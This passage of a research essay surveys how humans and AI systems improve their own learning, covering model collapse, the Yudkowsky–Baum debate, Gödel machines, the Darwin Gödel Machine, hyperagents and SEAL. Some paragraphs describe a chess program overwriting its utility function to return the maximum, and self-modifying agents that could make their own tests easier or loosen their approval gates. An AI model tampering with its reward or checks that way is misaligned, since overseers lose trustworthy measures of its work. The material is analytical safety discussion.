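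Researchers call the general problem model collapse, in which generative models get worse as each generation trains on more of the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. Filtering synthetic data with a verifier is another remedy. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in a simple statistical model, that the benefit varies with the amount of synthetic data and with how biased and how selective the verifier is. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), filtering can do harm when an organisation has little data of its own and keeps only the synthetic examples that resemble that data, because this removes the variety that later rounds of training need.

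An accurate check does not prevent collapse either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own attempts at a fixed set of programming tasks, with an automatic grader marking each attempt right or wrong. In one long run, the share of tasks the model solved on the first try rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with different random starts showed the same rise and fall. Lin attributes the fall to the model concentrating on a shrinking range of patterns that had earned rewards and losing more general programming skills. Because the model trained on its own attempts, less varied attempts would also have given it less varied training data.

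Lin then compared changing the update rule with changing when training stops. After a chain of ten short runs, the model solved an average of 11.8% of tasks with the basic rule and 20.7% with a newer rule that scores each attempt relative to a group of others. The newer rule helped the model carry its gains from one run to the next, but performance still fell by about 17 points from its peak within each run. Lin got 22.2% by keeping the basic rule, continuing from the best saved version of the model and cutting the next run short. The two remedies are too close to rank with only three to five chains per method.

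## Humans choosing what and how to study

A student who wants to know more has several kinds of choice. She can pick a subject. She can pick a study method, such as testing herself with the book closed instead of rereading it. She can learn a general thinking tool like algebra, which she will use in subjects she has not met yet. She can also act on her brain more directly, for instance by sleeping well before a lecture so that she remembers more of it.

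When a student picks a subject, she changes her inputs and, through them, her learned state. Sleep changes her learning mechanism, since a rested student learns more from a lecture than a tired one who knew just as much beforehand. Study methods and algebra are harder to classify because they are part of her learned state but also affect what she learns from the next book. Much of the disagreement about whether people already modify themselves is about cases like these.

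### Weak and strong self-improvement

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided improving processes into an improver and the content it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content builds on itself. In a strongly self-improving process, better content also makes the improver better. His examples of the weak kind were evolution working on the genes of early humans and human brains working on culture. His only example of the strong kind was hypothetical, an AI that rewrites its own code, and he thought no known natural process worked that way.

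Learning can speed up even when the learner's underlying ability to learn stays the same, because existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to acquire. A Spanish speaker will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only English, even if their memories work equally well, because the Spanish speaker already half knows many of the words. Yudkowsky explained the growth of human knowledge similarly. He argued that each discovery made others easier, so progress sped up while people relied on "essentially constant brainware".

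Applying the distinction requires defining the improver. If the improver is only the brain, learning algebra does not improve it. If it also includes the techniques a person has learned, learning algebra does improve it, and human culture counts as strongly self-improving.

### Baum's objection

The computer scientist Eric Baum raised this problem on a mailing list in July 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) quoted Baum's message and answered it point by point in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*.

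Baum argued that the top level of an intelligent system may be as simple as an auctioneer that only compares bids from rival modules and lets the highest bidder act. Such a system can become more intelligent by gaining better modules while the auctioneer stays the same, so Baum saw no special advantage in rewriting the top level.

Suppose an auctioneer in the delivery program selects which module will correct the weight after each record, and modules that have made good corrections can bid more. At first gradient descent is the only module. If a module that uses Newton's method joins, it will soon outbid gradient descent, and the program will use Newton's method to learn from every later record. The auctioneer still runs its original code, so Baum was right that a fixed part, even at the top, does not keep the learning mechanism fixed.

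Yudkowsky replied that the question of top levels had little to do with self-improvement. He said an AI could use all its intelligence to improve itself, and it hardly mattered which layer did the work or which layer got better. That is fair, but it also means that a constant part of the human brain makes human progress weak only if that part does the learning.

Baum's second argument was that language had allowed people to hand down "thought-programs" and improve them over generations, which he thought was enough to explain why humans and apes diverged. He thought some of these programs change thought itself, such as the axiomatic method (deriving conclusions from a few stated assumptions) and recursion (solving a problem by reducing it to smaller versions of itself). Another was theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, which he suggested people had developed further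 through bedtime stories and fiction. He said he did not understand any real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

Learning algebra can change how a person learns from later experience. Suppose two people learn that a 2 km delivery took 14 minutes and a 4 km delivery took 24. One knows no algebra and may just remember the two facts. The other treats the time as a fixed part plus a part proportional to distance, and works out that loading takes 4 minutes and driving takes 5 minutes per kilometre. She can now predict the time for a trip of any length. Their brains may store memories by the same rules, but they have learned very different things from the same two deliveries. Algebra has extended her learning mechanism by widening the range of predictive rules she can learn, at least for problems she recognises as suitable.

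Yudkowsky accepted that much of our mental software might be cultural, but he compared the instructions people pass on to sequences of levers to pull on an enormously complex machine that none of them built. A person told to try to falsify her theories may learn to think better, but carving the same words on a rock does nothing to the rock. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, picked up some human culture but could not have learned what a college student learns. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the power lies in the "firmware", the brain's built-in routines, which people cannot rewrite.

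The examples of the rock and the bonobo show that learned techniques need a brain that can use them. But a computer program carved on a rock does nothing either, so the examples do not show that the techniques leave a person's way of learning unchanged. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that a child raised in isolation might be little more than a chimpanzee, in which case culture may be as necessary as firmware.

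Yudkowsky had a better argument, which he called a "cheap shot": he challenged Baum to speed up his neurons from 200 to 200 million cycles a second by thinking, or to give himself a hundred times as much brain the same way. Baum's thought-programs have never done anything like that. The point about hardware is hard to dispute, but Yudkowsky's extension of it to firmware was a guess. He reasoned that because evolution had designed both, equally large improvements were probably possible in both.

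### The protected interpreter

In 2008 Yudkowsky restated his position by comparing the brain to a protected interpreter, a program that runs other programs and that they normally cannot alter. He argued that our discoveries leave the brain untouched, and that it has the same main parts as the brains of the first farmers. He made a partial exception for inventions such as writing and science, which do guide how people think, but he considered their effect on the brain shallow. For example, the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not start revising all her beliefs that way as a result.

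However, she could use the theorem whenever she worked on paper. Suppose one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. By the theorem, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, though many people would guess that the chance is very high. Learned methods of reasoning are a bit like a second interpreter that runs, more slowly, as a program inside the first. They let a person draw conclusions that her untrained judgement would have missed, as long as she makes the effort to use them.

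Others in the 2008 discussion objected to treating the brain as the whole system. One commenter wrote that people do not think with their brains alone, because culture shapes their brains and machines augment them. Tim Tyler gave the example of the computer industry, where engineers use computers to design the next generation of computers. His example partly answers the criticism that a chip designer cannot speed up her neurons, since she can replace her processor with a faster one.

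If the system includes the computers, the part that does the improving has changed a great deal, and humanity is already strongly self-improving to some degree. The parts that stay the same limit how far this can go. Suppose a chip takes ten days to design, with eight days of human thought and two of calculation. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the total to just over eight days, but getting below eight would require computers to take over some of the thinking. Tyler also expected a dramatic change once humans were no longer involved, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how to describe past progress than about what would happen in the future.

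Over a much longer period, culture may have changed the brain too. Yudkowsky argued in a 2002 chapter that the growth of knowledge had not had time to change the brain significantly since modern humans appeared. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that culture and genes have been entwined for more than a million years (Harvard Magazine, 2023). In his account, humans evolved a long childhood, during which the brain is easily rewired, so that the young could absorb the knowledge their group had accumulated. If he is right, accumulated knowledge did improve the human brain, by making it better at learning. But this happened through natural selection over tens of thousands of generations, without anyone directing it.

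### People who choose their examples

Psychologists can run a rough version of the replay check on people. In a "yoked" experiment, one person chooses what to see and another receives the same material in the same order.

Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, reviewed reasons why people who choose what to study might do better. They can concentrate on what they do not yet know and uncover information that passive observation would never reveal, and they may remember the material better. Gureckis and Markant also warned that the limits of these advantages were poorly understood.

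Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, compared people who learned categories by selecting examples with people who received them, including yoked partners, who saw the examples another person had selected. Performance depended on the learner's role and the structure of the problem. Their explanation is that people select examples to test their current hypothesis, so a yoked partner with a different hypothesis sees examples chosen to test someone else's. The Atari agents that trained on another agent's games had a similar problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of choosing, and found that people did better still if they received examples passively before they began to choose. This makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about a problem has little basis for choosing useful examples.

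Very young learners may not benefit at all from choosing what they study. In *Word learning from a tablet app* (2020), some toddlers chose which objects they would hear named, while others of the same age heard the names of objects that another child had chosen. The toddlers who did not choose learned the words better.

*An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* (2016) tested the yoked design in real courses with about 2,000 students. Half of them chose the order of their practice problems in an online tutorial, and each of the others followed the order chosen by a student with a similar pretest score. Across both groups, the average score rose from 72.4% to 84.3%. Among the students who chose, those who tended to stay with one concept before moving to the next did better on a later exam. Among the students who were given an order, this pattern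 was not associated with exam scores. The finding is only a correlation, so the order may have suited the students who picked it, or stronger students may have preferred it.

### Better study methods

In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether doing something oneself helps when the evidence is identical. They taught 95 children aged five to seven what determines how much water an object displaces. Children in the active group predicted each outcome before seeing it. Children in the yoked group watched the predictions of a fictitious child, which came from a statistical model of an ideal learner. To deal with the mismatch between yoked partners, the researchers matched the model to each child's initial beliefs, so the predictions were about the same as the child would have made, or slightly better. Neither group influenced which objects it saw.

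The active group scored 91% on the final test and the yoked group 81%. On transfer tasks, which required children to apply the idea in new ways, they scored 75% and 67%. These gaps are less certain than they look because Brod and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance, and many children scored close to the maximum on the final test. The active group also started slightly higher, at 45% compared with 41%, and did not improve significantly more than the yoked group.

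Even if the effect is real, it is compatible with the claim that choosing helps a fixed learner only by changing its inputs. Those inputs include everything that reaches the learning mechanism, and what appeared on the screen is only part of it. A child who commits to a prediction and then sees it fail has had an experience that a child who only watches has not. Making predictions can therefore improve learning by giving the same mechanism more to learn from.

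Self-testing is a better-established method. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either read a passage four times or read it once and try to recall it three times. After five minutes the rereaders remembered more of the passage (83% against 71%), but after a week they remembered less (40% against 61%).

A student can use self-testing in any subject with something to remember, so its benefits can spread widely. Its effect on any one body of material is narrower. In 2018 Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard combined 192 results on whether self-testing helps with questions unlike the ones people practised. They found a moderate average advantage over restudying, of 0.4 standard deviations. The advantage was among the weakest for material that people had seen at the start but not practised recalling. Self-testing therefore seems to strengthen the memories that the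 student retrieves rather than improve memory in general, which ought to help with that material too.

Whether the method is part of the learning mechanism therefore depends on what we want to predict. To predict how much the student will remember from her next textbook, we should include the method, because she will use it on the book. The method is irrelevant to how much she will remember of a story she overhears on a bus.

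### Changing the rate of learning

Sugiyama, Schweighofer and Izawa (2023), in *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process*, tried to change how fast people learn by rewarding or penalising the learning itself. Their 80 participants reached for targets without being able to see their hands. On some trials the experimenters rotated the cursor 5° away from the hand's true path, and people adjusted their next reach without noticing. A standard model describes the adjustment as

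x(k+1) = αx(k) + βe(k)

where x is the person's current correction for the rotation, e is the gap between where she expected the cursor to go and where it went, α is the share of the old correction that she retains, and β is her learning rate. Someone with a β of 0.3 who meets a 7° rotation for the first time will correct by 2.1° on her next reach. If her β rises to 0.4, she will correct by 2.8°.

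After each rotated trial, the cursor disappeared for one reach, and the experimenters measured how far the hand had shifted. They then showed a score worth money. Half the participants scored better the more they had learned, and the other half scored better the less they had learned. When the scores were penalties, the two groups came to differ in both retention and learning rate, even on separate test trials without scores. When the scores were gains, only retention differed. No participant reported aiming differently on purpose.

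So the same error, starting from the same correction, came to produce a different amount of learning. This changed the learning mechanism in the same limited sense as the delivery program's adjustable step size did. Sugiyama and colleagues propose that another learning process, driven by reward, tunes the two rates. The participants wanted a better score, but the experimenters decided which way the rates would move. The change applied only to errors about the same size as those the participants had experienced.

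Other experiments on reward and learning speed conflict. According to *The effect of reward on motor learning* (2024), some found that punishment sped up learning and reward did not, while others found that money alone was enough to speed it up. Lehnberg, Paul and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation*. Their 66 participants moved a cursor by joystick under a 40° rotation. They could steer all the way to the target in one task, but in the other they lost control after the first 8 mm and could only watch the cursor glide on. Winning or losing money made people more accurate in the steering task and had no detectable effect in the gliding one. Some of what looks like faster learning under reward may therefore be better steering during the movement.

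Steering is a less likely explanation for the result with penalties, because Sugiyama and colleagues hid the cursor while they measured the shift and paid participants for learning rather than accuracy. But the effect on the learning rate comes from comparing two groups of 20 people, so it needs replication.

Neuroscientists have clearer evidence at the level of single connections. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with activity, and earlier activity also affects how readily they do so, which is called metaplasticity. Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed an influential rule for this in 1982:

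change in strength = η · x · y · (y − θ)

Here x is the activity of the incoming cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell and η is a small constant. The threshold θ rises when the receiving cell has been very active and falls when it has been less active. If θ is 10 and an input drives the cell to an activity of 12, the connection strengthens. If a period of high activity then raises θ to 15, the same input and the same activity weaken the connection. Kirkwood, Rioult and Bear reported results of this kind in 1996. Connections in the visual cortex strengthened more easily in rats raised in the dark than in ordinary rats, and two days of light were enough to reverse the difference.

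### What people control

Metaplasticity changes the brain's update rule, which no textbook does, but a person has very little control over it. She could sit in the dark for a week, sleep more or take a drug, and any of these might make some of her neural connections easier or harder to change. But she could not choose which connections, or replace the rule that moves the threshold for changing them. Yudkowsky observed that we can have thoughts about thoughts but not about individual neurons, and that we cannot consciously inspect or adjust how we form memories or reinforce skills.

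Koch describes human self-knowledge in similar terms. People can usually say something about their goals and strategies but very little about how they recognise a face, and their control over the neural level is weak or indirect. Even their accounts of their own choices are unreliable, and Koch cites experiments in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

People have the most control over the changes that least affect their learning mechanism. A student can freely choose her subject, but that choice doesn't change the mechanism. She also controls her study method, but it helps only with the material she applies it to. Learning algebra has a larger effect, because it lasts and lets her learn relationships that she could not have expressed before. She can decide to learn it, but other people designed it, and it still depends on a memory and attention that she cannot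 redesign. Shifts in learning rates and synaptic thresholds change the mechanism most, and she is usually unaware of them.

Editing the genes that build the brain would let people deliberately change it at a deep level. When a commenter asked about this in 2008, Yudkowsky expected slow returns, because we know so little about how genes affect brains and each round would take 18 years. He added that a generation with an average IQ of 140 could still change society almost beyond imagining. But, like mate choice, gene editing would change the children's brains, not the parents'.

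## How a system can change its own learning mechanism

People have little direct control over how their brains learn. A computer program can have much more, because its update rule is code that it may have permission to edit. Researchers have designed several systems with that permission. These systems differ in what their designers let them edit, what prompts an edit, and how they decide whether to keep it.

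### Actions that choose the next policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes mathematically how a self-modifying agent differs from an ordinary one. In the standard model, an agent takes an action, receives a percept (an observation, perhaps with a reward) and then acts again. Its policy, π, specifies an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. The agent's actions change its environment, and they affect the agent only through the percepts it then receives.

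In the self-modification model, every action has two parts:

a(t) = (m(t), π(t+1))

Here m(t) is a move in the outside world, and π(t+1) is the policy the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. If the agent can name only one policy, the model reduces to the standard one.

A policy covers every possible history, so it already includes the way the agent learns. This is why Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps updating its estimates of how good each action is, involves no policy modification. The agent may turn left at a junction today and right tomorrow under the same policy, which specifies in advance how each history changes the agent's estimates. The delivery program also follows a single policy as long as it uses gradient descent.

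A program can name a new policy without changing its update rule, and the reverse is also possible. The delivery program could name a policy identical to its own except that the weight is now 5, and it would still use gradient descent. If its designer had written it from the start to switch to Newton's method after 100 records, it would change its update rule without naming a new policy. Under the model, accidents can also change a system's future policy, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer.

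Everitt and colleagues use the model to ask when an agent with this power would misuse it. In one example, a chess program is rewarded for winning. Its utility function measures how good an outcome is, and it finds a bug that lets it replace this function with one that always returns the maximum. The edit gets the highest possible score if the program judges the future by the function it will have then, but a low score if it uses its current function, because the edited program would stop trying to win. They prove that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how its modifications will affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function.

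### Keeping the changes that pay

Early learning programs could not change their own learning mechanisms, so the survey by Ren and colleagues classes them as advanced learners. It reserves "true self-improvement" for systems that inspect and rewrite their own operating logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. However, its formal definition for modern agents is looser and includes a model that generates its own experience while an outside optimizer updates its weights. AlphaGo Zero worked this way, with a fixed learning algorithm, so the survey's historical classification and modern definition are hard to reconcile. The historical classification is closer to the distinction between learning and self-modification.

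EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, was an early program that edited its own methods. It stored its rules of thumb as code that it could alter and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive changes. A system without such a user needs another way to tell good edits from bad ones.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey, proposed one in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm keeps a change to the learner only while reward per unit of time keeps rising. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the condition as

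R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < (R(t) − R(c₂))/(t − c₂) < …

where R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the times of the changes still in force. The average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it. If the condition fails, the system undoes its most recent changes until the condition holds again.

Suppose the delivery program earns a point for each accurate prediction. It earns 20 points in its first 100 minutes, makes change A, earns 30 in the next 100, makes change B, and earns 50 in the 100 after that. Its average is 0.33 points a minute since the start, 0.4 since A and 0.5 since B, so it keeps both changes. If it had earned only 25 points after B, the three averages would have been 0.25, 0.275 and 0.25. The average since B would then be lower than the average since A, so the program would undo B and keep A.

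The algorithm evaluates a change by the reward that follows it, including reward from later changes. If A brings little reward by itself but helps the program find a very good B, A also gets credit for B's reward. This lets the system keep a change that makes it better at finding improvements. But a change can also meet the condition by luck. If the company's routes became simpler just after B, the program would keep B even if B had no effect.

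### A weight matrix that changes itself

In ordinary training, a separate program adjusts a network's weights. In a self-referential weight matrix, which Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, the weights also determine how they themselves change. Irie, Schlag and colleagues built a practical version in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022).

The matrix W multiplies each input, as any layer of a neural network does, but the result has four parts. One is the layer's output. The others are a key k, which picks out a stored value to change, a query q, which looks up the value to change it to, and a learning rate β. The update is

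W(t) = W(t−1) + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

where v̄ is the value that W currently gives for the key and v is the value it gives for the query. The function σ squeezes the learning rate into the range from 0 to 1, φ turns the key into positive numbers that add up to 1, and ⊗ applies the change to the parts of the matrix that the key picks out. If the key picks out a single column with a value of 2, the query's value is 6 and σ(β) is 0.5, the column's value moves halfway, to 4.

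Irie and colleagues compared this network with an earlier design, DeltaNet, in which one set of weights stays fixed after training and controls the changes to another set. The self-referential network has only one set, so each update can alter the keys, queries and learning rates that later inputs will produce. The same input can therefore cause a larger change the second time than the first.

The two designs did about equally well at recognising five new kinds of image from a few examples. On a set of photographs, both scored 47.0% with one example of each kind. With five, the self-referential network scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. In another test, the images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, and the self-referential network scored 53.3% on the photographs against DeltaNet's 50.4%. One would expect an adjustable way of learning to help with such a switch,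 though the advantage is small.

Before the network runs, researchers use ordinary gradient descent to find initial weights that lead to useful changes later. While it runs, nothing checks whether a particular change was good. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes those initial weights as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm". The update formula and the size of the matrix stay fixed, so whether the network changes its learning mechanism depends on how that mechanism is described, as with the adjustable step size.

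### Changes that require a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that could rewrite all of its own software. The software initially has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing reinforcement learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment and the utility function. The utility function is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

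The proof searcher generates possible rewrites until it can prove that making one now would yield more utility than leaving the software unchanged. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace the learning method, the proof searcher or both. Leaving the software unchanged includes continuing to search, so the proof must show that the rewrite is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

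The axioms determine what the machine can prove. If one axiom is that every trip takes the same number of minutes per kilometre, a Gödel machine running the delivery program could prove that Newton's method finds the right weight from a single record. It would still have to prove that the gain outweighs any loss from switching. If the axioms allow any relation between distance and time, the machine can't prove that Newton's method will find the right weight this way, even though the method might work very well on the company's actual routes.

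Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some improvements even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs took too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That is true if the aim is certainty, but engineers regularly adopt improvements without proof because they can try them and measure the results.

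The hardware stays fixed, including the way it executes instructions. The machine could rewrite its utility function, but the replacement would have to qualify under the current one, which is the difficulty Koch raised about changing a criterion.

### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model). The agent can run commands and edit files, including those in its own scaffold.

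In each round, the DGM picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The model examines the agent's logs from a set of coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to the agent's code. The DGM tests the new version on the tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best final agent scored worse than their parents.

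After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to view only part of a file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the DGM had not used during the search, the original scaffold solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5%.

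Editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also make better edits. To test this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of their system in which the original agent made every edit. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. That suggests the better agents in the full system were also better at producing their successors.

The DGM could not change the language model's weights or the procedure that had trained them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues discuss agents that rewrite their own training scripts but leave that for future work. The DGM therefore changed how an agent turns the results of past attempts into new code, but not how a neural network learns from data. This is a change to the learning mechanism if the system is the whole agent and its code is part of what it learns, but not if the system is the language model alone.

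The rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents also stayed fixed, and so did the handwritten procedure that turned logs into an instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which performs the task, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. Over repeated runs, hyperagents added a persistent memory of what earlier edits had achieved and code for tracking scores from one version to the next.

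The best evidence that they had changed how they learn comes from a transfer test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for robots, and applied them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader:

| What they transferred | Median improvement in grading accuracy |
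|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both agents | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, and it carried over to a task the system had never seen. Koch's transfer test is designed to detect this kind of shift in a system's whole way of learning. The size of the gap is partly an artefact, though, because the initial grader scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format, and a meta agent could gain a lot by fixing that. In a longer comparison, where the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.64 and new ones scored 0.61, which is not a statistically significant difference. The earlier experience clearly gave the system a head start, but may not have raised the level it could eventually reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating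 improvement.

### The parts that stay fixed

Every one of these designs leaves something out of the system's reach.

| Design | What the system can edit | What prompts an edit | What judges the edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | Its policy, including how it changes the policy | Decision points throughout its life | Reward per unit of time | The reward and the rule for undoing changes |
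| Self-referential weight matrix | All the weights in a layer | Each input | Nothing while it runs | The update formula and the size of the matrix |
| Gödel machine | All its software | Finding a proof | The proof, under the current utility function | The hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Each round of the search | Scores on coding tasks | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the procedure for writing instructions |
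| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the code that proposes edits | Each round of the search | Scores on the chosen tasks | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that such fixed parts will hold agents back. They say that current self-improving agents depend on loops designed by humans, who decide what the agent should learn, how it should learn it and how to measure progress. They expect these loops to fail when an agent meets a new kind of task. For instance, training on reasoning that led to correct answers may improve an agent's mathematics but not its motor skills. They also expect a fixed loop to suit an agent less and less as it becomes more capable, for example when it gets better at producing solutions but not at checking them. They want agents to take over more of the job of evaluating and adapting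 their own learning.

One case is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It keeps track of what it can do, chooses its next goal accordingly and saves each new skill as a piece of code. But it acquires every skill through the same procedure, which it cannot revise, so it has a great deal of influence over its inputs and very little control over its learning mechanism. Voyager did better than a version that followed a curriculum designed by an expert. That result is a good reason to let an agent choose what to learn, but it isn't evidence about whether the agent should also redesign how it learns.

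In the hyperagent experiments, the original DGM, whose procedure was designed for coding, had a median score of zero at predicting which papers conferences would accept. After researchers rewrote the procedure by hand, it scored 0.59. Hyperagents, which can change this procedure themselves, scored 0.71 without that help, though the difference was not statistically significant. Letting the system change its own procedure therefore saved people the work of redesigning it for each task, but did not clearly produce a better procedure than the one researchers wrote.

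The parts that hyperagents could not edit also matter. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four methods for evolving agents, including hyperagents, with the language model's weights frozen. All sixteen evolved agents could solve some tasks that their starting versions had failed in all eight attempts, but could no longer solve some that those versions had solved. One hyperagent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10. Eleven of the sixteen became more reliable on average, but eight of those eleven cost more to run.

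They also found that the highest-scoring agent was never the best one to build on, and that strict rules for accepting new versions could discard useful ones. The fixed outer loop usually handles both choosing the agent to build on, called the parent, and accepting new versions. Wang, Wang and colleagues got better results by redesigning these and other steps, so human engineers could still improve the loop in ways that the agents could not. Research since *Hyperagents* has mostly kept the same limits on what agents can change. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) adds a program that forecasts the effects of an edit, but keeps the model's weights, the evaluators and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

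A system can change deeply even when one part of it stays fixed, as with Baum's auctioneer. A good reason to keep the evaluation fixed is that a hyperagent that could edit its own tests could raise its score by making them easier, much like the chess program that replaced its utility function. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping the outer loop fixed makes their experiments safer and more stable but prevents full self-modification.

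### A limit from learning theory

A system that freely changes its learning mechanism can also lose the ability to learn reliably from a limited amount of data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, in their 2025 paper on the statistical limits of self-improving agents, divide the changes a system can make to itself into five kinds:

- **Algorithmic** changes affect the update rule, such as switching from gradient descent to Newton's method.
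- **Representational** changes affect the set of predictors the system can express.
- **Architectural** changes affect how information flows through the system, for instance by adding a layer or a planning module.
- **Substrate** changes affect the computer and memory that the system runs on.
- **Metacognitive** changes affect how the system selects and approves its other changes.

The paper examines how each kind of change affects the set of predictors the system could end up with. Representational changes can enlarge that set, as in the polynomial example, while a new update rule usually does not. Architectural changes matter because of the predictors they make possible. The paper treats a program that switches update rules as an ordinary online learner with a more complicated procedure, much as Everitt and colleagues treat Q-learning as a single policy.

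The paper measures the size of a set of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above a cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label one point "yes" and a higher one "no". Rules of the form "yes between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two points in any way but cannot label three points "yes, no, yes". Each extra interval adds 2 to the dimension.

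Suppose a learner may add an interval whenever that improves its fit to the data. With 500 intervals, it can match any labels on 1,000 points, even labels chosen by coin toss. Each added interval improves the fit, but once the learner can fit any labels, a perfect score is no evidence that it will predict the next point's label correctly.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a guarantee of learning holds if and only if the set of all predictors the system could reach has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the source of the data, to get close to the best predictor in the set with high probability. Limiting the VC dimension at each step is not enough, because a system that can move through endlessly many one-rule sets, each with a VC dimension of 0, may be able to reach every possible rule. Once the VC dimension of the reachable set is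 unlimited, a better update rule cannot restore the guarantee.

This is a worst-case result. Large neural networks often predict well even when such theory offers no useful guarantee, so a system that exceeds the limit may still learn well. The DGM works in a general-purpose programming language and selected its agents on a small number of tasks, which is the kind of process the paper describes as risky. Its gains still carried over to tests it had not used. The theorem also assumes the examples are independent draws from a source that never changes. A learner that chooses its own inputs breaks that assumption, so the guarantee applies only to control over the learning mechanism.

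The paper suggests a rule with two gates for staying within the limit. A change must keep the system inside a set of predictors whose size the designers capped in advance, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most that a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the measured error has to fall by 0.05, for example from 0.30 to 0.25. Even if the first measurement was 0.02 too high and the second was 0.02 too low, the true error has fallen by 0.01. If the system starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best predictor in the capped set has an error of 0.10, the system can make at most 20 such changes. Designers can set a higher cap when they have more data.

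The guarantee holds only while the gates stay intact. A system that can edit its own approval rule may have a reason to weaken it, since a looser rule lets through changes that look good on the data at hand. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the gates impossible to change, enforcing them from outside the system, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have solved the problem, because whatever enforces that requirement also needs protection.

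## Language models that write their own training data

A language model can write its own training data or the settings for its next round of training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from MIT in which a single output, called a self-edit, can do both. A self-edit can let the model influence what it learns from and give it some control over how it learns, so SEAL is a good test of whether these two powers can be distinguished in practice.

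### SEAL's two loops

SEAL begins with some material to learn from, such as an encyclopedia passage, and a test on that material. The model reads the material and writes a self-edit. A fine-tuning procedure then trains a copy of the model on the self-edit, and the copy takes the test. This process, called the inner loop, uses LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

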